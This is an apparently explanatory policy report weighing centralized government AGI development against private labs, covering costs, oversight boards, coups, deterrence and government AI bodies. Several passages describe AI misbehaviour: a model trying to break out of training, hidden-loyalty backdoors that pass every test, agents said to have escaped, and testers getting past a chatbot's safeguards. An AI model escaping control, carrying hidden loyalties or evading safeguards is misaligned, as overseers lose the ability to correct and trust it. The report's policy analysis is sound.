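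The project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. New gas-fired plants planned for 2027 would have a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably too low, because it appears to assume that chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed draw only 40% of their rated power. Chips in a training run draw most of their rated power even at that speed. At Epoch AI's later price of $38 billion per gigawatt, three years of Apollo-scale spending would pay for about 19 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice what those gas plants could supply.

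Berg and Ho mention other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might persuade the US government to start a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available.

Company spending has since weakened the comparison with Apollo. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and 2.7 times the annual Apollo figure. The Council on Competitiveness' *Hyperscalers* (2026) reported that investment by the big cloud companies, including Oracle, was approaching 2% of GDP. Much of this money goes to serving customers and to things other than AI, and it is spread across competing companies. Even so, an Apollo-scale government laboratory built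 alongside the companies would have a smaller budget than theirs combined.

The government's main advantage would come from pooling the leading developers' computing power. In December 2025 the five leading American developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s, 3.6 times OpenAI's share. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. But pooling would also end the private competition that now attracts investment, and taxpayers would have to replace that money.

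The 2027 date is no longer achievable because no project started. At the usual growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, the companies would reach 2 × 10^29 operations on their own in about 2030. A three-year, Apollo-scale program that began in 2027 would probably finish less than a year ahead of them.

### The case for one project

The strongest reason to centralize is that a sole developer can pause without losing to a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing companies could do only by agreement. Also, if every AGI project has some chance of producing a system that nobody can control, fewer projects mean fewer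 chances of that happening.

Security is Aschenbrenner's main concern. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, saying China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. That is hard to verify from outside, but a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites also found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. The government can vet staff, guard buildings and share intelligence about spies. It can do most of this for private companies too, so the security argument supports government involvement more than it supports a government monopoly.

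Aschenbrenner also argues that elected governments should control military power, and that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever made. He does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command it. Courts, laws and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, he writes, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested." He was writing seven months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

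He would allow private civilian uses once the dangerous period is over. Boeing built bombers for the Air Force before it used the technology in passenger jets, and he expects AI companies to do something similar. He does not say who would decide when that period had ended. The officials running the project would have the best information about the danger, but they would also have a strong interest in continuing the project.

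### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She proposes seven safety features to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. The most important are a board with binding authority and a right for any member of the technical staff to stop a training run.

Suppose the government takes over the hypothetical company's run of 4 × 10^27 operations. Before training starts, the engineers must give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. A supermajority of the board must approve it. During the run, a junior engineer sees signs that the model is trying to break out of its training environment. She calls a designated senior colleague, who halts the run. He has had no contact with the model, so it cannot have persuaded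 him to let the run continue. Within about an hour, she sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within a few more hours, and the board decides whether training resumes.

If the run finishes, the board votes again before the next stage of training, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to any new system. A spy could abuse the right to halt a run, but only briefly, because longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis.

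For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, a system for rushing intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees with less urgent concerns could take them to a panel outside their chain of command, where someone else would present the case to keep them anonymous.

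The AGI board would consist of civilian technical experts. It would be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the nuclear board's members, up to five in total and no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. Congress would give the AGI board a veto, which the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers never had.

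Hastings-Woodhouse would still limit the board to judging technical safety, leaving strategic uses of AI to others. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 objected to the weapon itself, so a board with these powers could not have blocked it on those grounds.

Two teams would work below the board. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its rules and whether those rules worked. The other team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the people who manage the risks, because having to balance safety against other goals may bias their estimates. She also proposes a laboratory outside the secret part of the project to develop ways to verify a treaty, so that the government could change course if AGI proved too dangerous.

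She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for a system much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. A president who started the project to beat China would find a long pause hard to accept and could look for board members with lower standards. Experts disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk, so the president would have many candidates to choose from.

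### Forethought's case against centralizing

The research nonprofit Forethought compares one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes that centralizing is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but emphasizes how uncertain this is.

Forethought accepts that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also benefits safety, because companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

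A single US project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. If a six-month lead grew to a year, for example, the project could stop for six months and still be six months ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and bureaucracy might slow the American project, both of which would shrink the lead. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to use the lead for a pause.

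A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks on it would be more serious and start earlier. Forethought suspects that centralizing would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who worries most about theft by China.

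A single project would concentrate power in several ways. The rest of the country would lose the independent experts best able to expose misconduct in the project. The project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so businesses, journalists and opposition parties might have access only to much weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Congress could require the project to share its models and stay out of politics, but a government can reverse those requirements, whereas a company that faces competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

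How people weigh these dangers depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept a serious risk of dictatorship in exchange for a slower, more careful project. But this makes sense only if the project would be slower, and Barnett and Scher assume it would race.

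Forethought also denies that centralization is inevitable. Rising costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants control for national security reasons can use contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

Forethought's researchers think that choosing between one project and several matters less than getting a good version of either. One version they like would limit the central project to basic model training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Another would keep several developers but require a central body to approve any much more capable model. Forethought later studied a project run jointly by several governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026),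 but does not currently plan to continue that work.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument about power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also for Forethought. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

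Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey him. Someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passes every test but serves them at a critical moment. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

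A single project makes it easier to give AI models hidden loyalties and to keep the best model within a small group. If one laboratory supplied the models for the army, the tax agency and the courts, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, and no rival laboratory would have the skill and motive to find it. A president's allies inside the project could also keep its best model for themselves for several months without any competitor releasing something similar.

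This undermines Aschenbrenner's comparison with the military. The armed forces already have enough weapons to seize power, and the country relies on officers to refuse to take part. That protection disappears when AI replaces the officers. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that employees could not prevent it because AI would have replaced most of them. Moving the systems to the government takes them away from that executive but gives them to an institution that already commands the army and the police.

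### How other countries might respond

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require it to arrive quickly and be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are rational and know what is at stake.

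If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have reason to attack its data centers or the factories that make its chips before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might start with hacking or a limited conventional strike, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The project could avoid this danger if its rivals failed to understand the threat, if it stayed secret, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. A project using many gigawatts of electricity could hardly stay secret. And if the rivals have a good chance of winning, there is also a good chance of the outcome the project is supposed to prevent.

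Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose a government values both sides holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.6, so it should hold back. At 40%, the values are 2.2 and 2.4, so it should race. Inspections can therefore prevent a race by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. If racing alone were worth 4 and both sides holding back only 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the government trusted its rival.

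Whether a government would prefer shared restraint to winning a race to superintelligence depends on how dangerous winning would be. Katzke and Futerman rank shared restraint above winning because they think the winner would still face a high risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of losing its own democracy. A government that expected to manage those risks would prefer to win. Katzke and Futerman also hoped that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks less realistic now that companies sell their frontier models to hundreds of millions of people and use the same models to do AI research.

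*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would be easy to see and would invite sabotage. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of sabotage deters countries from making a bid for dominance through AI. Rivals can disable such a project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centers.

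Deterrence of this kind works only if governments know when a rival has gone too far, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why they may not. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI abilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. A government might attack a project that was years from success, or wait too long. A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may also be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis, even though some analysts doubt that superintelligence could defeat every such deterrent.

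Private companies could also provoke sabotage if they came close to superintelligence, so ending the government project would not remove the danger. A government project adds an official military purpose and more secrecy, and it puts the work in fewer places, where an attack could do more damage. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, announcing an American project as a race against China could help prompt China to start racing.

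### Which checks answer which dangers

Courts are most useful against misuse of the government's legal powers. A cloud company could challenge an order to hand over its chips, or demand compensation for them, and an engineer could contest a prosecution. Judges act slowly, though, and only when someone brings a case. If the work is secret, the people it harms may never learn enough to sue. A court could almost never stop a dangerous training run in time.

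Congress would control the project's money and legal authority. It could require Senate approval for the project's leaders, as Aschenbrenner suggests, and make the project's powers expire after two years unless it renewed them. These checks would help restrain a president who tried to expand the project or keep its best models for himself. They would do less to restrain a race with China, judging by the atomic program, which its overseers in Congress wanted to grow faster. Legislators who doubted the project would need their own technical advisers and access to the project's secrets.

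Inspectors are the best protection against loss of control and hidden loyalties, because detecting either requires someone to examine the models. They need the authority to stop a training run, and they need to report to someone the project's director cannot fire. Foreign inspectors could also reassure other governments, but every detail they see may help a rival's program. Katzke and Futerman call this a tradeoff between transparency and security. A country could ease the tradeoff by letting foreign inspectors verify how many chips the project runs, and for how long, without showing them the code or weights.

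Separate teams help guard against shared mistakes and secret loyalties. The United States has had two nuclear weapons design laboratories since 1952, when Livermore opened as a rival to Los Alamos, and their scientists review each other's work. An AGI project could have two teams train models independently and search each other's models for hidden behavior. The teams would bring back some of the racing that the project was supposed to end, and each would be another place for spies to infiltrate. They would also be a weaker check than independent companies, because the official in charge of both could order them to merge.

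## What government AI bodies can do today

A government that took over AGI development would start with the staff, machines and legal powers it already had. In the United States these are mostly in the Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories, and in a small testing center at the Department of Commerce. Britain has the AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies that test frontier models.

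Testing a model, regulating its developer and training a rival model take very different resources. A few dozen specialists can test a model if they have access to it. Regulating the developer requires a law, and neither the American nor the British testing body has the legal power to order a developer to change or withdraw a model. Training a rival requires hundreds of researchers and computing power close to the companies' own, and no American or British government body has trained a frontier model.

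### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes 26 challenges, including fusion energy, water supply and nuclear cleanup. Building AGI is not one of them. IFP contrasts the mission with the Manhattan Project, which had one goal.

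The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants frontier models designed for scientific work such as protein folding, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) had already provided $150 million for similar work, in which the laboratories would prepare scientific data with industry and begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science. The section doesn't define "self-improving", so a law against self-improving AI like the one Casar wants would have to specify whether this program could continue.

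The department has awarded $320 million for a shared platform of data, models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and offered another $294 million to teams working on the challenges. Most of this money came from its existing budget. For 2027, the president requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and build supercomputers. When IFP wrote, the House had signaled it would leave this money out, and the Senate was still deliberating.

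In July 2026 the department finished selecting the first projects for the challenges. Skinner (2026) counts 278 awards, including 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories and 19 by companies, and reports that they will share up to $5 billion. The $5 billion is probably a ceiling that depends on later funding, because it is far more than the $294 million in the call for applications.

The laboratories have roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, though most work on physics, energy or weapons. Some have recently lost their jobs. According to the American Institute of Physics, Representative Deborah Ross supported the mission but complained that the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists".

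The department also has supercomputers that can perform more than 4 × 10^21 operations a second, using about 230 megawatts of electricity, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). The speed figure counts low-precision calculations and can be several times higher than the speed the machines would reach in training, so electricity use is a safer basis for comparison. OpenAI was using about eight times as much electricity at the end of 2025. If the department's machines do as much calculation per watt as OpenAI's, they are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

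At that speed, the hypothetical company's training run of 4 × 10^27 operations would take seven or eight months. But the machines are in several states, use chips from different makers and are already used for other work, including nuclear weapons simulations. The department would also need to run experiments before the final training run. If that run took a tenth of the total computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole program would occupy every machine for about six years.

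### The US testing center

The Biden administration created the testing center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it toward national security and foreign AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the new wording to diplomats' emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence now has to define it even more carefully, because the executive branch uses almost the same word for ordinary AI.

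According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. It has assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone could download the model, so the center did not need Z.ai's cooperation. But it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

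The center gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. IFP puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates each technical employee costs about $350,000 including overhead, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 of them even if the center bought no computing. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise the center's funding to $28 million in 2027.

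The center has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the center was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the center had stopped publishing research, and staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would work under the president's science and cybersecurity advisers.

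Some people think the move could bring the center more attention and money, but critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. The administration's wider testing program is also secret. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the government had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September. Secret tests can warn a president about a company's model, but they would be much less useful for overseeing a state developer, because Congress might never hear that the president's own project had failed them.

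### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023, has more money and more stable leadership. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could quickly complete a 32-step attack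 on a corporate network that would take a skilled person 20 hours. In another test, its staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that sum would buy a data center of about 50 megawatts, compared with OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. The institute needs much of that access for testing. In July it warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

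The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safety practices but keep their training methods secret. Either way, a team that can defeat a model's safeguards may still not know how to build the model.

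The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, and it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Britain also has no law specifically on superintelligence, although its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in the autumn that it had effectively banned the technology. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the data centers and energy to build superintelligence and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese cites, thinks the copyright argument overstates the law, because a developer who copies work without permission risks a lawsuit but usually commits no crime. Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger, but the same shortages would equally constrain a British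 state laboratory.

The institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A state developer would have to rely on the same methods.

### The gap with a leading company

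The government figures are tiny next to those of a leading developer.

| | Energy Department | CAISSI | UK institute | Leading company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.2 billion requested for the AI and quantum office in 2027 | $10 million a year | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter on compute and infrastructure (Anthropic) |
| Computing power | About 230 megawatts | No large cluster of its own | Priority on £1.5 billion of shared public machines | 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (OpenAI) |
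| Researchers' pay | Set by the contractors that run most laboratories | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | Packages worth millions of dollars for some researchers |

Anthropic spends an amount equal to CAISI's annual budget on compute in a little over two hours, and an amount equal to the British institute's in less than a day. The $1.2 billion request would cover 11 days of Anthropic's compute spending. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, has an annual budget of about $8 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

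Companies also use their own models to speed up research. By August 2026, AI systems were completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research. A government laboratory can buy similar help, but only with models that a company is willing to sell, and usually later than the company itself has it. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

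IFP also says government knows much less about frontier AI than the companies do. Competition leads companies to keep much of their knowledge secret, and government has too few experts to brief policymakers often or in detail. A state developer would need much more of the companies' knowledge than a tester does, including which experiments failed.

### What money could and could not fix

Closing the testing gap would cost little. IFP estimates that CAISSI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP's estimate includes less than $6 million for computing, so even with the full $84 million the center could not train a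 large model. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, the center would get $850 million.

With funding, the government could also rent computing power. But IFP doubts that the Energy Department should try to lead in computing, because industry spends so much more, and suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator.

Law as well as budget limits what government AI bodies can pay. If Congress doubled CAISI's budget without changing the pay rules, the center could hire twice as many people but still could not pay most of them more than $195,200. Special federal pay categories allow somewhat higher salaries for senior scientists. The national laboratories have more freedom because contractors employ most of their staff, but the law limits how much of each salary a contractor can charge to the government. That limit was below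 $700,000 in 2025, though agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers.

Some people will accept much less money to work in public service. Many of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions, and its co-founder Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Such people have been enough to staff an institute of about 100, but this is weak evidence that a government could hire and keep several hundred of the best AI researchers, particularly since some of the institute's staff see the job as a temporary "tour of duty".

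A ban on private AGI work would narrow the gap between government and company pay. Researchers earn millions because several companies are competing for them, and a ban would end that competition within the country. A state developer would then have to pay less than today's salaries, only enough to keep researchers from moving abroad or taking other technical jobs. Today's salaries are a better guide to the cost of hiring before a ban, or of staffing a regulator such as Sanders and Casar's proposed department while the companies still operate.

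Hiring speed is harder to fix. The federal government has recently taken an average of about 100 days to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance can take more than six months. More investigators would shorten the wait, but the government normally grants clearances only to citizens, which would exclude many of the companies' researchers regardless of pay. A government could take over the hypothetical company's chips in a week. If it also wanted to classify the project, it would have to wait for most of the engineers to get clearances, start with the few who already had them, or keep the work unclassified for several months.

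### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would give the Department of Energy the legal power over developers that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacks. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers above the bill's computation threshold would have to take part and hand over technical details, including model weights, on request.

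Government testers would attack the models at least as aggressively as real attackers would. Where feasible, outside experts would run their own classified assessments. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

A bad test result, however, would not block a model's release. The bill bans deployment only if the developer fails to participate or to provide what the department asks for. The bill would still let a company that cooperated fully sell a model that testers found could help people make a biological weapon. The department could propose stricter rules, but Congress would have to pass them.

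The ban covers only release outside the developer's custody, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the agents that escaped in July 2026. The department could have asked for technical information about the model beforehand, because the duty to participate can begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who argues that testing before release is not enough and that the government also needs reports of later harm. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

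The minimum fine is $1 million a day, which Biometric Update calls high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The ban on deployment would be a stronger threat to a developer of Anthropic's size, because it would cut off the revenue from a new model.

The department would have to draw up options, including nationalization, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, then update it every year. The plan would cover licensing and automated monitoring of AI hardware. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

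The choice of department creates a conflict of interest. The Department of Energy owns laboratories and supercomputers, so it would be an obvious choice to run a nationalized developer. The officials advising Congress on whether to nationalize might therefore be recommending a large expansion of their own department. The bill also doesn't limit how long the department may keep the model weights it collects. Those weights could give a state developer a head start, because its engineers would have copies of the models even if the companies' researchers refused to join.

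S. 2938 also provides no money for the program. As of December 2026 it had not become law, and like S. 5493, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### If the companies had to stop

The government's AI programs depend heavily on the companies that a ban would restrict. By July 2026, the Genesis Mission's partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). That is more than the $614 million the department had by then awarded for the platform and offered in its first call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the companies that have signed agreements with the department. It is also building some of its new supercomputers with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia (Department of Energy, 2026).

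Britain relies on companies in the same way. The government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. If a ban made the companies withdraw those models, the laboratory could lose credits worth up to twice what the government is spending.

A ban's effect on these programs would depend on what it covered. If it stopped only new training runs, companies could keep supplying their existing models, and most of the scientific work could continue. A law as broad as the precursor rule in S. 5493 might stop companies from supplying many of those models too. To keep using them, a government would have to buy the weights, obtain the right to run them, and find engineers to maintain them.

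The testing bodies would have less trouble finding models to test under a universal ban, because existing models and foreign models that anyone can download would still need study. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Its staff could also help inspectors judge whether a project had broken the ban. But nobody could lawfully make new frontier models, so the staff would no longer see them before release, and in time they would have less experience of what a violator might be building.

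Under a private-only ban, the testers would have to examine a state developer, and the companies' voluntary agreements would be of no use. A company has reasons to cooperate, such as finding faults before customers do and avoiding stricter laws. A secret government project with no customers would have fewer, so its testers would need a legal right to see the models. They would also need to recruit from outside the project. The British institute's leaders include former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but if one state laboratory employed nearly all the country's frontier researchers, most qualified inspectors would be its current or former employees.

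## Public and private development compared in rockets and the human genome

A state laboratory would need more than a bigger budget to be as inventive as the companies it replaced. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that government control of AI would slow progress and politicize it. He was criticizing nationalization and government shareholdings, but most of his reasons apply equally to a ban that leaves the state as the only builder. Rockets and the human genome are useful tests of his argument because in both fields a company did work that a public agency was also doing or could have done.

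### Thierer's innovation argument

Thierer thinks of a market as a way to discover which ideas work. Many firms try different approaches, most fail, and others copy the successes. A government owner would have to choose among approaches before anyone had tested them. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. An official picking a national champion in 2020 could not have picked Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

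He also expects state control to bring reviews, licenses and compliance rules that favor existing methods, leading firms to put their effort into pleasing officials. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter chose to run the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

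But the airlines were regulated private companies, so this example counts against Sanders and Casar's charter system at least as much as against a national laboratory. Thierer's picture of thousands of competing entrepreneurs fits AI products better than frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Small firms could still build products if a state laboratory shared its models, as Forethought suggests.

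The loss of variety that would come from having a single project is harder to dismiss. In the late 2010s DeepMind put much of its effort into systems that learned to play games, while OpenAI bet on ever larger language models. A single project might have backed only one of these approaches.

The Defense Department paid for the network that the internet grew out of, and the National Science Foundation supported the internet's main American backbone until 1995. Thierer credits the internet's success to companies' freedom to experiment without permission, which fairly describes the commercial internet but not its government-funded origins. Nuclear power also began with years of government research before Congress opened it to companies in 1954.

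### Cost-plus contracts and milestone payments

NASA has hired companies to build its rockets since its founding in 1958. Its experience with SpaceX therefore compares two ways of paying private companies, and provides little evidence of how government engineers would have done. Zapata describes both in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA reimburses the company's costs, including any overruns, and adds a fee. It supervises the work closely and ends up owning the hardware. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears the overruns, and if NASA is buying a service through a partnership, the company also keeps the vehicle.

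Suppose NASA and a company expect a rocket to cost $100 million, but it costs $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a $10 million fee, NASA pays $160 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $110 million, the company loses $40 million. If the rocket had cost $70 million under that fixed-price contract, the company would have kept the $40 million difference. NASA can divide the fixed price into milestone payments, each made only after the company passes an agreed test.

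In 2005 NASA set aside $500 million to help companies develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), a NASA history of the program, describes the agency as an investor and adviser. NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in 2006. Kistler could not raise enough private money, so NASA ended their agreement in 2007 and then replaced the company with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. NASA could drop a failing developer because it had another one, which a country with a single AGI project could not do.

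### NASA's estimates for Falcon 9

NASA used a computer model to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost under the agency's usual practices, and published two sets of results in *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011).

| | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Estimate after a visit to SpaceX | $1,383 million | $443 million |
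| The later estimate with the same cost items on both sides | $900 million | $443 million |

SpaceX spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to Falcon 9's design. NASA verified both figures. In testimony to the House Science Committee in May 2011, SpaceX compared the $390 million total with NASA's first estimate of about $4 billion.

That ratio is much too large. The analysts learned on a visit to SpaceX that the company had reused more existing hardware than they had assumed, and they corrected some of the weights in the model. These changes cut the traditional estimate by almost two-thirds. The new figure still included about $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and unexpected costs, which the commercial figure left out. Without those items, the traditional approach costs about twice as much as the commercial one.

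Even the two-to-one ratio depends partly on the analysts' assumptions. They assumed an efficient team, lean management, stable requirements and no oversight in the commercial case, and a less efficient team and unstable requirements in the traditional case. Because they assumed the difference in efficiency, the result can't show that government oversight makes a team inefficient. NASA's cost estimators acknowledged that the model's database contained no commercial projects. SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, few layers of management and doing most of the work itself. It estimated that every dollar it sent outside the company really cost $3 to $5, because subcontractors added their own overhead and profit.

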